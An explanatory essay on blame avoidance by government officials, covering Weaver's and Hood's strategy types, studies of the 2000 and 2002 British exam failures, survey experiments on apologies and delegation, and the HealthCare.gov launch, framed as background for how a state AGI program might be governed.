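# Blame avoidance in government and the design of a state AGI program

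## What is blame avoidance, and why do officials practice it?

Blame avoidance is a term from political science for what officials do to prevent, limit or redirect blame, before or after something goes wrong. It covers a minister's excuses at a press conference as well as more mundane choices, such as leaving parole decisions to an expert commission or using a formula to set next year's pensions. Most of the research concerns either cuts to the welfare state or how public administration is run, both in crises and day to day.

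Blame avoidance matters for AI because a government might decide to build the most capable systems itself. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. In a state AGI program, a government owns, directs or exclusively contracts for the development of AGI. The officials in charge would be accountable for a hazardous technology, and the steps they took to protect themselves could affect who runs the laboratory, how much it publishes and which safety rules it follows. Political scientists have started to study the connection between AI and blame. *The Politics and Governance of Blame* (Oxford University Press, 2024) considers, among other questions, how machine learning and algorithmic governance affect assumptions about blame. The stronger evidence comes from older fields such as public services, medicine, nuclear work and spaceflight,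 and any conclusions drawn from it about AGI are inferences.

### The two parts of blame

Blame is the judgment that a harm was avoidable and that a particular person or body was responsible for it. *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance* (Hinterleitner and Sager, 2016) adopts the Oxford scholar Christopher Hood's two conditions for blame, that the public perceives a loss and that it perceives someone as responsible for that loss. Blame requires both. People who regard a flood as an act of nature may suffer badly without accusing anyone, and a reckless order that happens to hurt no one rarely makes the news.

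Both parts are perceptions, so they vary with circumstances as well as with the facts of the case. A loss seems larger when it is sudden and concentrated, or when it offends a value that most of the public shares. Responsibility is clearest when an official was directly involved and few other bodies took part. Outsiders struggle to tell who is at fault for late and overpriced government projects because so many public agencies and private firms are involved, and they blame one another. None of this depends on elections. Autocrats, too, can evade blame more easily when several actors share power and their responsibilities are hard to tell apart, according to *Autocratic blame games*, on the political science site The Loop.

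### Why officials fear blame more than they want credit

*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) made the founding argument that politicians want above all to avoid blame for unpopular actions, and care less about claiming credit for popular ones. They do so because voters have a negativity bias, meaning they react more strongly to real or potential losses than to gains. A government that takes a hundred dollars from one family and gives a hundred to another should therefore expect more anger than gratitude. Weaver concluded that politicians will give up discretion, the freedom to decide case by case, even when keeping it would offer them good chances to earn credit.

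Officials also put avoiding blame first because, Weaver reasoned, those who fail at it will probably lose their jobs and be unable to pursue any other aim. Hinterleitner and Sager extend the point beyond votes, since blame also threatens the careers, reputations, institutional power and perhaps legacies of appointed officials.

Voters may not punish governments so reliably. *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk* (Wenzelburger, 2014) points to findings that voters do not systematically punish governments that cut welfare benefits. These findings challenge Weaver's premise but probably do not refute it. Governments may make cuts mainly where they can hide them or share the responsibility, in which case the lack of punishment would be a result of blame avoidance. Fear of punishment can also change behavior even when it is mistaken, because officials respond to the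 threat they perceive, as Hinterleitner and Sager stress. A popular government may therefore push through a hated measure without worrying, while a nervous one may guard against punishment that would never have come.

Andrew Massey notes in a review of Hood's work that Hood took care not to overstate fear of blame as a motive, since politicians and senior managers also seek credit.

### Weaver's list and Hood's three families

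Weaver gave the common ways of avoiding blame colloquial names. Politicians limit the agenda to keep dangerous issues from coming up for decision. They find a scapegoat, or pass the buck by handing the decision to someone else. They jump on the bandwagon, deserting an unpopular position for the popular one. They circle the wagons, spreading responsibility over so many policymakers that no one takes the full blame. They also tie their own hands with automatic rules, which again means surrendering discretion.

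Christopher Hood (1947–2025) grouped moves like these into three common types of strategy. He set these out in his article *What happens when transparency meets blame-avoidance?* (2007) and covered them at full length in his book *The Blame Game* (2010).

A presentational strategy limits blame by influencing perceptions through argument, excuse, apology, timing or silence. For example, a minister might keep a low profile until reporters move on. An agency strategy limits blame by allocating formal responsibility, such as through delegation. Officials who must decide whether to release dangerous prisoners early might rely on an expert commission, and can then cite its advice if a released prisoner offends again. A policy strategy, which some writers call operational, limits blame through the choice of policies and procedures, especially rules that remove discretion. If a legislature ties pensions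 to inflation, for instance, no member has to vote on this year's increase.

Most of Weaver's moves fit one of the three families. Passing the buck and circling the wagons are agency strategies, and automatic rules are policy strategies. Scapegoating is presentational when it consists of an accusation, although the accusation is easier to make if the official has already delegated responsibility to someone else. Limiting the agenda belongs partly to two families. Silence about a problem is presentational, but Hinterleitner and Sager also count quiet policy design as limiting the agenda. They cite Switzerland, where economic integration with the European Union is contentious and officials increasingly reach international agreements behind closed doors and adapt national law only indirectly. Jumping on the bandwagon fits least well. It changes what a politician supports, so it is closest to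 policy, but much of its value depends on how the politician explains it. The overlaps cause little confusion if one asks whether the official is changing the public account, the division of responsibility, or the rules of the work.

### Before and after a failure

Machiavelli advised rulers to be both foxes, who recognize traps, and lions, who frighten wolves. Hinterleitner and Sager use this image to distinguish two kinds of blame avoidance. Officials act as foxes when they prepare for blame before a failure (anticipatory blame avoidance), and as lions when they defend themselves once blame has begun (reactive blame avoidance). A potentially blameworthy event either passes unnoticed or reaches the political agenda. If it reaches the agenda, the official either escapes the consequences or suffers resignation, demotion or a damaged reputation.

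Agency and policy strategies need preparation, because officials usually cannot set them up on the spot and a hasty version lacks credibility. If a minister creates a safety board the week after an explosion, few people will accept it as the responsible party, because it had no authority when the explosion happened. To create one in time, the minister needs to know where trouble may come from and needs the formal power to move duties around, sometimes against the will of those who would receive them.

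Preparing for blame in advance also has drawbacks. An official who delegated a task, or made it less visible, has little claim to the credit if it goes well, and nobody can delegate everything. Officials therefore have reason to save these devices for the issues likely to bring the most blame, so Hinterleitner and Sager expect to find more delegation, automatic rules and independent regulators in fields that are politically charged and prone to crisis. A state AGI program would very likely be such a field. If Hinterleitner and Sager are right, officials would already be protecting themselves when they wrote the program's founding documents, years before any accident.

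Presentational strategies need no such lead time. Officials can use them early, by keeping a reform quiet, or late, by justifying, excusing and reframing. Once accusations are public, presentational strategies are most of what officials have left, though a blamed official can still open an inquiry, propose a symbolic reform or demote a subordinate. By then the official no longer has to weigh avoiding blame against claiming credit, and will use whatever resources it takes. Earlier preparation still helps, because a minister who has already delegated can blame more people and deny responsibility more believably.

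### A formula for expected blame

Four quantities are enough for a rough account of what an official stands to lose:

**expected blame = p × d × s × L**

Here p is the chance that harm occurs, d is the chance that people notice the harm and see it as avoidable, s is the share of responsibility they give to the official, and L is the penalty, such as a lost job or a ruined reputation. The formula is a simplification meant to keep the argument clear. It treats the four terms as independent, but d and L both rise with severity, because a very severe harm is harder to hide and brings a heavier penalty.

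The sequence that Hinterleitner and Sager describe corresponds to the last three terms. Whether an event reaches the agenda roughly corresponds to d, and whether the official then suffers for it depends on s and L. Their model starts with an event that has already happened, so it omits the chance of the harm itself, which p represents.

| Family | Term it usually lowers | When it alters real risk |
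|---|---|---|
| Presentational | d, by keeping a harm quiet or making it look unavoidable; sometimes s, through an excuse, or L, through an apology | Seldom directly |
| Agency | s, by giving formal responsibility to another body | When the other body does the work better or worse |
| Policy | d and s, because an official who followed a rule made no visible choice to criticize | When the rule itself prevents harm or causes it |

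Because the terms multiply, an official who halves s gains as much protection as one who halves p. But halving s does not reduce the real risk to the people exposed to the hazard, which is the probability and severity of the harm itself, whoever takes the blame. That risk falls only when p falls or the harm becomes less severe. An official who thinks only of blame will therefore choose safety when it is the protection that takes the least time and money. Safety often takes more of both. A better containment system may take years and a large budget, while changing the terms of a contract may take an afternoon.

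Fear of blame can still lower p. Massey reports Hood's view that it keeps people from bending health and safety or anti-corruption rules, which is a real benefit where the rules are good. By Massey's account, Hood also thought that officials busy avoiding blame tend to manage risk rigidly and without much thought. Which effect is larger will vary by workplace and can't be determined from the theory alone. Researchers have had more success with the other terms, because they can run experiments on how much a public statement or delegation changes whom people blame.

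### The problem of motive

A strong objection from critics of the theory is that officials' motives are rarely observable. Boerbaitz, reviewing *The Blame Game*, sees two ways to prove that an act was blame avoidance. One can expose what the official really wanted, which is more reliable but seldom possible, or guess at it from the consequences. Suppose an agency director hands decisions to semi-independent expert units. The director will say that experts work better without interference from above, and in many cases that is true. But the reorganization also gives the director some distance from the units' mistakes, and the new structure alone doesn't show which reason came first.

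Hinterleitner and Sager acknowledge this difficulty and add to it. Officials in trouble can use fragmented structures to deflect blame even if nobody built them for that purpose, so evidence that a structure deflects blame does not establish why it exists. Very effective preparation is also hard to study because the blameworthy event never happens. They suggest comparing fields that differ in their blame risk, or working backward from an institution to the decisions that produced it. But comparing fields could mislead, because dangerous fields may have more independent expert bodies simply because they need more expertise.

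In an earlier attempt to separate the motives, *Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) examined six British systems of risk regulation to see whether organizations facing demands for openness responded by solving problems or by shifting blame. Only three had come under substantial pressure of this kind. Their responses varied, and the overall pattern fitted a mixture of explanations in which preventing blame was prominent. The sample is too small to support a strong conclusion. *On credit and blame* (2017) argues more broadly that scholars constantly invoke both motives without clearly understanding either. It recommends treating blame as part of how governments make their actions legitimate, and paying more attention to the public's side of it instead of looking only at officials' calculations.

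Hood replied that officials do not always have to choose between protecting themselves and being effective. Boerbaitz gives the example of a director who, after a failure, hands some of the office's powers to an advisory board. The board may deflect future blame and also make the organization work better. Weaver's later *Policy leadership and the blame trap*, published by Brookings, supports this view. It recommends two strategies from Weaver's earlier work, passing the buck to a temporary commission and circling the wagons, because they can help rival parties reach agreements that they could not reach in public.

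The reply makes the theory hard to test, because if one act can serve both purposes, almost any reorganization is compatible with the claim that officials acted out of fear. This matters less for studying a hazard than for studying politicians. Investigators can look into whether a new board lowered the chance of an accident, or only the director's share of responsibility for one, without knowing what the director intended.

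## Can officials limit blame by what they say and when they say it?

Researchers have followed newspaper coverage of two British exam failures and run survey experiments in the United States to test how well presentational strategies protect officials. Denials and attempts to shift blame often failed, and some were followed by more blame. People tended to think better of officials who accepted blame, but held them no less responsible.

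### The main moves

An official can deny that there is a problem, and if people believe the denial, nobody needs to look for a culprit. An official who offers a justification admits the event but defends it, for example by saying that more students failed their exams because standards are higher. One who makes an excuse admits that something bad happened but disputes their part in it, for example by pleading ignorance or blaming a subordinate's mistake. One who apologizes mostly gives up on such arguments, seeks a lighter penalty and hopes the public will consider the matter closed.

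Officials can also try to divert attention by announcing something more newsworthy, or by publishing an awkward report on a day when another story fills the papers. Or they can keep quiet, which sometimes means withholding a document, as the British government did with the full report on the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. A state AGI program could withhold far more if its work were classified. The exam study and the experiments did not test changing the subject or timing an announcement, so their results apply only to arguments, apologies and silence.

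### The staged-retreat hypothesis

Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007), in *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, proposed that officials under sustained attack respond in a predictable order. They first deny the problem. When they can no longer do that, they admit the problem but deny responsibility for it, and they admit responsibility only under further pressure. Officials concede more at each stage, so an official who mainly wants to avoid blame has reason to stay at each one for as long as possible.

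Each position comes in three versions:

| Position | Versions |
|---|---|
| Deny the problem | Deny it outright; admit a problem but call it minor or worthwhile; deny it and attack the critics |
| Admit the problem, deny responsibility | Open an inquiry into who was responsible; name someone else; accept only a minor or technical share |
| Admit both | Explain what went wrong; offer an institutional apology, compensation or other remedy; accept personal fault, perhaps by resigning |

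The hypothesis concerns only the order of the three positions, and evidence could contradict it. If officials went straight to admitting responsibility, Hood and colleagues would have to conclude that something other than fear of blame motivated those officials. They also expected exceptions, such as after a major terrorist attack, when no one can plausibly deny that there is a problem. Denial should last longest where outsiders cannot see the harm for themselves.

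### Two exam failures

In August 2000 the Scottish Qualifications Authority, which ran Scotland's school-leaving exams, failed to deliver complete and correct results. It had merged two exam boards, introduced a new qualification and installed a new computer system all at once. Some 16,748 of about 147,000 candidates had missing or incomplete data. The English failure of 2002 concerned grading standards. Exam boards had altered grade boundaries, perhaps to quiet complaints that A-levels were getting easier, and regrading later raised the overall grades of 1,945 candidates. Both failures were avoidable and threatened students' university places.

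Hood and colleagues collected 431 stories on the failure in Scotland and 231 on the one in England, from six newspapers per country over about 100 days. They graded the stories on a five-point scale of blame. At the lowest level, even the government's usual opponents are quiet or approving. At the highest, its usual supporters have turned against it and there are calls for resignations. They then sorted the officials' responses into the nine versions in the table.

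Ministers loosely followed the predicted order. They took 14 days in Scotland and 18 in England, counting from the start of the outcry, to make anything like a full admission. Estelle Morris, the English education minister, resigned on day 71 (counting from the day the results came out), after ministers had used every other response in the table. The early steps departed from the predicted order. In both countries ministers announced an inquiry before denying there was a serious problem, and in Scotland the exam authority's chief executive resigned on day 3, which left ministers with no obvious person to dismiss when the criticism continued.

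Ministers also later reversed their retreat. On day 45 Morris sacked the head of the Qualifications and Curriculum Authority, England's exam regulator, who then made damaging allegations about ministerial interference. Ministers had to defend themselves again. Later, when fewer students turned out to have wrong grades than people had feared, ministers went back to denying the problem.

The exam bodies fitted the hypothesis less well than the ministers did. Scotland's authority combined reassurance with apology from the start. The English regulator never accepted responsibility, and the head of OCR, the board that had issued the faulty grades, kept the job. The minister had no legal power to dismiss the head of OCR, which was not formally a public body. Hood and colleagues suggest that personality may explain some of the variation, and that the two education ministers might have produced different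 sequences if they had swapped places.

### Did the statements reduce blame?

Blame on one day resembles blame on the day before, so a drop after a minister's speech may have been coming anyway. Hood and colleagues allowed for this with a time-series model. In simplified notation:

**Yₜ = Σ ωⱼXⱼ,ₜ₋₁ + Nₜ**, where **Nₜ = μ + φ(Nₜ₋₁ − μ) + aₜ**

Yₜ is the day's blame score, which reflects the number of stories and their harshness. Each X equals 1 if a given ministerial step came the day before and 0 otherwise, and its ω is the estimated effect of that step. N is the blame expected without any steps, and a is random noise. N returns toward an average, μ, more slowly when φ is higher. The estimates of φ were 0.58 for Scotland and 0.86 for England, so unusually high blame faded within a few days in Scotland but lasted longer in England.

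None of the 11 Scottish steps had a detectable effect. They included playing down the errors, refusing to resign and apologizing while blaming the exam authority. On the day an outside report on the failure came out, ministers said nothing, and that had no detectable effect either. Seven of the 12 English steps did have one:

| Day | What the English minister did | Change in next day's blame score |
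|---|---|---|
| 35 | Denied responsibility, refused an independent inquiry | +29 |
| 36 | Denied interfering, refused to reissue grades, ordered partial re-marking | +34 |
| 37 | Promised a remedy, launched an independent inquiry | −38 |
| 39 | Denied interfering, blamed the regulator | −44 |
| 40 | Denied involvement, offered to disclose minutes | −9 |
| 44 | Promised a remedy and disciplinary action | None detected |
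| 45 | Sacked the regulator's head, promised regrading and university places | None detected |
| 46 | Counterattacked after the regulator's complaints | −28 |
| 51 | Blamed the regulator, denied responsibility | None detected |
| 63 | Promised a remedy again, with money for universities | −16 |
| 71 | Resigned, accepting full responsibility | None detected |
| 85 | Rebutted the regulator's allegations (after Morris had gone) | None detected |

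The day 40 result is the weakest. Hood and colleagues report it as significant at the 90 percent level in one place and the 95 percent level in another, though the estimate and its standard error fit the 95 percent level.

Blame rose after two attempts at instant rebuttal, on days 35 and 36. The evidence for admitting fault and fixing the problem is mixed. Hood and colleagues classify four of the five steps followed by a fall as including an admission combined with an apology or a remedy. But they also recorded an outright denial on three of those four days, and the same combination of denial and remedy came before the rise on day 36. Seven English steps included a remedy. Blame fell after four of them, rose after one and showed no detectable change after two. Blame also fell the day after the counterattack on day 46, which offered no remedy.

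The resignation's lack of effect is also hard to interpret. The model can detect only a temporary change on the following day, and a resignation generates stories of its own, so a slower calming effect would not show up. In Scotland, a modest effect could have been lost in the random daily variation, which was about 50% larger than England's.

Hood and colleagues also compared action with silence. After the English minister acted, blame fell the next day in 50 percent of cases and rose in 9 percent. After silence, it fell in 2 percent and rose in 11 percent. These figures are weaker evidence for acting than they appear, because ministers probably stayed silent mostly on quiet days, when there was little blame to reduce. *Reactivity, staged retreat and efficacy in blame avoidance*, a later paper by Hood, Jennings and Paul Copeland on four political scandals, treats the idea that officials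 act when blame is high as a separate hypothesis to test. If it is true, ministers will often act near a peak, and some of the fall that follows would have happened anyway.

Two cases are too few to show which statements work. England and Scotland differed in their ministers, newspapers, the kind of error and how quickly it came to light, and any of these could explain why statements seemed to matter only in England. Even within England, each step happened only once. The rises after days 35 and 36 came near the start of the outcry, when coverage might have grown whatever Morris said.

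### Experiments on excuses and accepting blame

Experiments avoid the timing problem because researchers randomly assign the statements people read. In *Avoiding Blame*, McGraw (1990) tested twelve excuses and justifications for a hypothetical assemblyman's vote for a budget bill. Explanations that appealed to past or future outcomes were among the effective ones, and reactions did not vary significantly with participants' sex, ideology or party. Each participant judged several explanations as if they were independent. McGraw acknowledged that this was not ideal, but the basic results held when each person saw only one.

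McGraw (1991), in *Managing Blame*, examined both how satisfied people were with an explanation and how it affected their opinion of the official. People can be satisfied with an explanation and still think less of the official who gave it. For example, a voter may accept that a minister received bad advice but conclude that the minister is not up to the job.

*Pass the buck or the buck stops here* (Miller and Reeves, 2021) compared accepting blame with passing it on in four experiments. Participants read about a mayor or governor facing a crisis. The executive either accepted blame, blamed someone else, or made a statement that did not mention blame. One experiment, about a flood, used 1,945 people from a nationally representative panel. The other three used the same online sample of about 880 people.

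| Crisis | Approved of the handling when the statement did not mention blame | Change if the executive accepted blame | Change if the executive blamed others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 29% | +23 points | −6 points |
| Bridge collapse | 52% | +20 points | −22 points |
| Budget shortfall | 42% | +20 points | −12 points |
| Heat wave | 38% | +18 points | −15 points |

Accepting blame also raised the share willing to vote for the executive by 15 to 21 points. Blaming others lowered it by 9 points in the budget case and 15 in the heat wave, and had no clear effect in the other two cases.

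In a follow-up with about 845 people, Miller and Reeves varied the executive's party and the severity of the crisis. Accepting blame still raised approval by 18 to 28 points on average. But when the heat wave killed twenty people, accepting blame raised the share who would vote for the mayor by only 1 point, compared with 21 points when people were hospitalized but none died. In the bridge collapse, the same death toll made almost no difference to the gain from accepting blame, so severity alone does not explain the result. There, the governor gained less approval among supporters of the opposing party.

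Participants in the four original experiments also divided 100 points of blame among the officials and agencies involved. Accepting blame never significantly reduced the executive's share, and it added about 7 points after the bridge collapse and 5 in the budget case. Blaming others reduced the share only in the budget case, by 6 points, and increased it by about 5 points after the flood and 4 after the heat wave. An executive who blamed a subordinate agency could therefore end up with more blame and lower approval.

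In the formula for expected blame, accepting blame reduced the penalty, L, but left unchanged or raised the executive's share of responsibility, s. Miller and Reeves estimate that between 41 and 83 percent of the gain in approval came from people viewing the executive's leadership more favorably, as measured by traits such as honesty and competence. The estimate assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both how people view the executive and whether they approve, which random assignment of the statements does not guarantee.

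They also tested a real case, the lead contamination of drinking water in Flint, Michigan, with 851 participants in March 2016. Only 8 percent of those who read no response from Governor Rick Snyder approved of his handling of the crisis. Reading that Snyder had taken "full responsibility to fix the problem" raised approval by 23 points. Reading that a task force held the state's environmental director primarily responsible made no significant difference. But only about a quarter of those who read that Snyder had accepted responsibility said he should stay in office.

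This may help explain why ministers wait two or three weeks before making an admission, even though admissions seem to work so well in experiments. Higher approval is little use to an official who still loses the job. The fictional governor in an experiment also faces no lawsuit over an admission and no opponent who will quote it for years. The experiments measure reactions to a single statement, usually before anyone has answered it.

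Opponents can undo a good explanation by offering a rival one. *Elites' Self-Explanations Fail When Others Hint at Hidden Motives*, a summary of an article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, reports three preregistered survey experiments in which politicians' explanations were ineffective against rival accounts that suggested ulterior motives. Even partisan sources with little credibility weakened the politicians' explanations. Marvel (2014), in *In the wake of public crises*, used the Boston Marathon bombings to study how people assign blame, and found that their answers depended on who made the accusation as well as who was accused.

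### Blame and the harm itself

All of these studies measured blame or public opinion, and none measured whether a statement made another failure less likely. The exam cases show that blame can be out of proportion to the size of a failure. According to Hood and colleagues, the English failure affected a considerably smaller proportion of candidates than the Scottish one, yet its political consequences were if anything greater. England's education minister resigned, while Scotland's moved to another post in a reshuffle.

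The daily results differ in the same way. The day-45 promise of regrading and new university places offered students a direct remedy but had no detectable effect on the next day's blame. The study's largest fall in blame came after day 39, when the minister denied interfering and blamed the regulator.

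## Does handing work to another body protect the people at the top?

Estelle Morris could blame the exam regulator in 2002 only because England had a separate one. Governments that use agency strategies create such bodies, or move work to them, before a failure happens. In most experiments on delegation, people blamed politicians less when someone else ran the service that failed. But the protection is only partial. The US health secretary resigned six months after the failed launch of HealthCare.gov, a government website that private firms had built.

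### Ways to hand work over

An arm's-length body is a public organization that works outside the daily control of elected politicians. One example was Britain's Child Support Agency, which from 1993 calculated and collected maintenance payments from absent parents. Its formula was far too complex, its new computer system never worked properly, and its backlog of cases kept growing. Opposition parties and tabloid newspapers aimed most of their attacks at the agency. Its chief executive resigned, but no minister resigned over its failures. The government did not replace the agency until 2008.

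Contracting out means paying a private firm or a charity to deliver a service under a contract that usually sets the price, schedule and standard of work. In a partnership, the government and another organization share the financing, work or control. In the early 2000s, the British government brought in two private consortia to finance and carry out the renovation of the London Underground. Critics warned that the government's large loan guarantees left too much of the risk with the public, and one of the companies, Metronet, went bankrupt in 2007.

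Officials can also merge, split or abolish bodies, or move duties between them, so the office that caused a failure may no longer exist when the failure comes to light. Staff rotation can protect individuals in a similar way, because the person who has to answer for a failure may have arrived after the mistakes were made. Several politicians held the ministerial post responsible for the Child Support Agency while its troubles went on. Those who left dropped out of the dispute, and a new minister or chief executive could ask for time to study the problem.

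All these arrangements have ordinary justifications. A contractor may have skills that the government lacks, or may do the work more cheaply because it serves many customers. In *Principals, agents, and passing the buck*, Mitchell (2021) accepts that delegation can make policymaking more efficient, but considers the usual theory incomplete because leaders also delegate to manage blame.

### Why legislators write broad laws

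Legislators can delegate decisions as well as services. The political scientist Morris Fiorina argued in 1982 that they give regulatory agencies broad instructions partly to avoid blame for unpopular results, according to *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (James, Jilke and colleagues, 2016).

Suppose a legislature wants cleaner drinking water. If the law sets a limit for each chemical, every member who votes for it has voted to make certain towns buy expensive filters. If the law instead requires an agency to keep water safe, members can support clean water now and side with the angry towns later, when the agency sets the limits. A broad law like this gives the agency discretion, whereas the automatic rules that Weaver described leave nobody with much. The agency may not want that discretion either. James and colleagues cite David Weimer's finding that regulators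 have handed rulemaking to the groups that the rules affect, again to avoid blame.

A legislator who delegates should lose some credit along with the blame. Delegating is still worthwhile if voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, as Weaver argued. Politicians who delegate may not even lose much credit. Albrecht, Korac and colleagues (2025), in *Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes*, asked 2,277 people in Germany who was responsible when public satisfaction with street cleanliness rose or fell. They gave the municipal service unit a high share of responsibility in both cases. They gave the mayor less, but the mayor's share was higher when satisfaction had improved, which suggests that a mayor can keep some credit for cleaner streets while staff take more of the blame for dirtier ones. The scenarios involved moderate changes in satisfaction,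 however, and people may hold a mayor more responsible after a serious failure.

### Shifting blame and obscuring it

Delegation can protect an official in two ways. Blame shifting moves blame from one actor to another, so it works only if people know who the other actor is. Blame obfuscation makes it hard for the public to tell whom to blame, and works best when few people are paying attention. In the formula for expected blame, shifting lowers the official's share of responsibility, s. Obfuscation can also lower s, and it lowers d because people may never notice the harm or trace it to a decision.

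Researchers who study the European Union expect an independent body to attract blame, because the government can plausibly say it did not make the decision and the opposition will find it hard to argue otherwise. They expect an external body, such as a private firm or a foreign government, to obscure blame, because journalists and opposition parties watch outsiders less closely than their own government's offices, and outsiders usually have weaker duties to disclose what they do.

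To test this, the researchers looked in seven newspapers from Germany, France, Austria and Britain and counted public statements that assigned responsibility. They compared the year after one decision to delegate with the year after a later one.

| Task | Change of delegate | Attributions counted | Share aimed at EU governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescuing indebted eurozone countries | From funds that governments controlled to the independent European Central Bank | 112, then 89 | 62%, then 34% |
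| Controlling the sea border | From Frontex, the EU's border agency, to the Libyan coast guard | 164, then 59 | 38%, then 31% |

When the central bank took on more of the rescue, the share of attributions aimed at governments fell by almost half, while the total number did not change significantly. When the Libyan coast guard took on more of the border work, the total number fell by nearly two-thirds, while governments' share did not change significantly. Both results match the predictions.

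The results could also have another explanation, which is that both crises had become less urgent by the later period. The researchers reply that falling urgency should have affected both cases alike, but the number of attributions fell sharply in only one. However, newspapers can lose interest in one crisis faster than in another. The sample also left out Italy and Greece, two of the countries these policies affected most.

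A body can be outside government without being independent of it. A private contractor is still dependent if the government sets its budget and approves its plans, as the United States has long done with the contractors that run its nuclear weapons plants. If the theory is right, a government with such a contractor will face fewer questions in quiet years, but will find it harder to claim that the contractor acted alone once a failure has drawn attention.

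### Photographs of bad streets

James and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on whether delegation reduces blame. They asked 1,000 people in England to imagine living in a place called Normaltown, where elected local politicians funded street maintenance, and showed them three photographs of dangerously damaged streets. On average, participants rated the streets 8.6 on a scale from 0 (extremely poor) to 100 (extremely good).

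Each participant then read one of four descriptions of who managed the work, supposedly from the local government's website. The researchers had looked at the websites of 20 English local governments to make the descriptions realistic. Sixteen described delegation within the local government, two described a private contractor, one presented politicians as managers, and one gave no information. Participants then rated how much the politicians were to blame for several aspects of the service, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely).

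| Who managed the work | Average blame of politicians | Difference from management by politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 80.6 | |
| A private firm under contract | 77.9 | −2.7 (not significant) |
| A unit inside the local government | 76.4 | −4.2 |
| No information | 75.4 | −5.2 |

Delegation to an internal unit reduced blame only in comparison with politicians who managed the streets themselves. People who knew nothing about the arrangements blamed politicians least, although not significantly less than under either form of delegation. A politician in Normaltown would therefore have gained most by never claiming to run the streets. James and colleagues suggest that a mayor who boasts of personally managing storm preparations will face a stronger backlash if the preparations fail.

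The experiment by James and colleagues gives little reason to think that delegating to public managers protects politicians better than contracting does. The gap between the internal unit and the contractor was only about 1.5 points and was not statistically significant. James and colleagues nevertheless concluded that delegation to public managers protects politicians and contracting does not. They suggest that people in England may blame politicians for choosing a private firm, and cite a poll in which 40 percent were concerned about private companies' involvement in public services, against 27 percent for charities and voluntary organizations.

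*A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* (Walker, James and colleagues, 2024) later repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in a Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea, and found that contracting to a private firm did reduce blame of politicians. The effects were typically weaker in East Asia, as the researchers had expected because of cultural differences. The original experiment had 250 people in each group and could easily have missed a real effect of two or three points, so the two studies may disagree less than they seem to. In a survey of 1,034 people about services that treated residents unequally, Americans also shifted some responsibility from the government to a contractor.

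These experiments are a much better test of blame shifting than of obfuscation. Researchers tell participants exactly who ran the service and then ask them to assign blame, so participants can't lose interest or fail to find out who was responsible. If delegation protects officials mainly by keeping people from asking who was responsible, these experiments will understate the protection.

### Delegates without a real choice

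An official might keep control of a decision while having someone else carry it out. This would not protect the official from blame if people judged responsibility by who had the power to decide.

Economists have studied the question with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money and the others must accept the result. In one version, the first player can delegate the choice to an agent, and another participant can then punish the players by taking money from them. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher found in 2012 that players who delegated an unpopular decision received less of the blame for it. In a related game by Grossman and Oexl, delegating reduced the first player's punishment even when the agent could not choose an equal division.

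Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, objected that these games do not measure blame directly. Players might take money from someone they didn't think had done anything wrong, and an unequal division is not obviously immoral. Hill instead gave people short descriptions of a legislature delegating to an administrative agency and asked how much blame each deserved. Participants blamed the legislature significantly less when it acted through an agency than when it produced the result itself, even when the agency was effectively powerless to change the outcome.

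So delegating seems to protect officials even when they keep control. An official who can shape a decision in private and have another office announce it may escape part of the blame without giving up any power. Software might also serve as the intermediary, though none of these experiments tested that. Officials may get less protection in real politics than in experiments based on short written descriptions, because journalists and opponents will try to prove that the delegate was only following orders. A more independent delegate should reduce this risk, since the official's denial would be harder to disprove.

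After a failure, the official at the top can also punish the delegate. *The blame-avoiding effect of sanction-based accountability and its boundary conditions* (2026) reports a series of survey experiments with 1,677 people, in which punishing a subordinate body reduced blame of the body that oversaw it. The effect was stronger when policy outcomes had got worse and weaker when people distrusted the overseer. Substantive sanctions reduced blame more than sanctions that only damaged the subordinate's reputation.

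The punished party in an experiment doesn't respond, but a real subordinate may have kept the emails and may accuse ministers in public, as the head of England's exam regulator did in 2002. The experiments also measured only blame, so they don't show whether the punished body did better work afterwards.

### HealthCare.gov

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required the federal government to provide an insurance marketplace for people in states that did not build their own. HealthCare.gov was the marketplace's public website. The Department of Health and Human Services first gave the project to a small new office whose director reported directly to the health secretary. In January 2011, the department moved the project to one of its large agencies, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the Medicare and Medicaid insurance programs.

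The move had practical reasons, since CMS had the money, technical staff and contracting office that the new office lacked. Blame avoidance may also have contributed. Several officials told the department's inspector general (HHS OIG, 2017) they had thought that placing the project inside a bigger organization might spare its budget from line-by-line scrutiny by critics of the law.

CMS then divided the work, and hired outside firms for most of the construction:

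| Who | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| White House staff | Substantial involvement in policy |
| CMS insurance center | Policy for the marketplaces |
| CMS information office | Technical side of the website |
| CMS acquisitions office | Contracts |
| CMS finance and communications offices | Budget; dealings with the public |
| CGI Federal | The core marketplace system, including the website's interface and application |
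| QSSI | The hub that checked applicants' data, and the system for creating accounts |

No one below the head of CMS was responsible for the whole project. When HHS OIG asked who had led it, staff named four different divisions, and several staff members named positions that had been vacant. Seven people held one director-level post in about four years, and 30 of 45 senior posts in the insurance center were vacant at some point. CMS considered itself the systems integrator, the party that makes the separate pieces work together, but managers at CGI Federal thought nobody was really doing that job.

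These gaps made it harder to act on bad news. CMS received 18 documented warnings about the project between July 2011 and July 2013. One consulting firm's reports went only to technical staff and another's only to senior officials, so neither group saw both. In late 2011 the White House's chief information officer recommended appointing a chief executive for the project. CMS gave the task to its chief operating officer in early 2013 but did not formally announce it, and staff recalled that "the group sort of knew." In its weekly updates, CGI Federal repeatedly reported delays, but its managers did not take their concerns to the head of CMS because they followed the usual chain of command.

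The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, described similar confusion in *Healthcare.gov* (2014). It was unclear who at CMS could approve a contractor's requests to spend money on extra work. The expected cost of the core system rose from $56 million to more than $209 million between September 2011 and February 2014, mainly because CMS kept changing the requirements. CMS also postponed a readiness review from March 2013 to September, weeks before the launch, and opened the site without verifying that it met its performance requirements.

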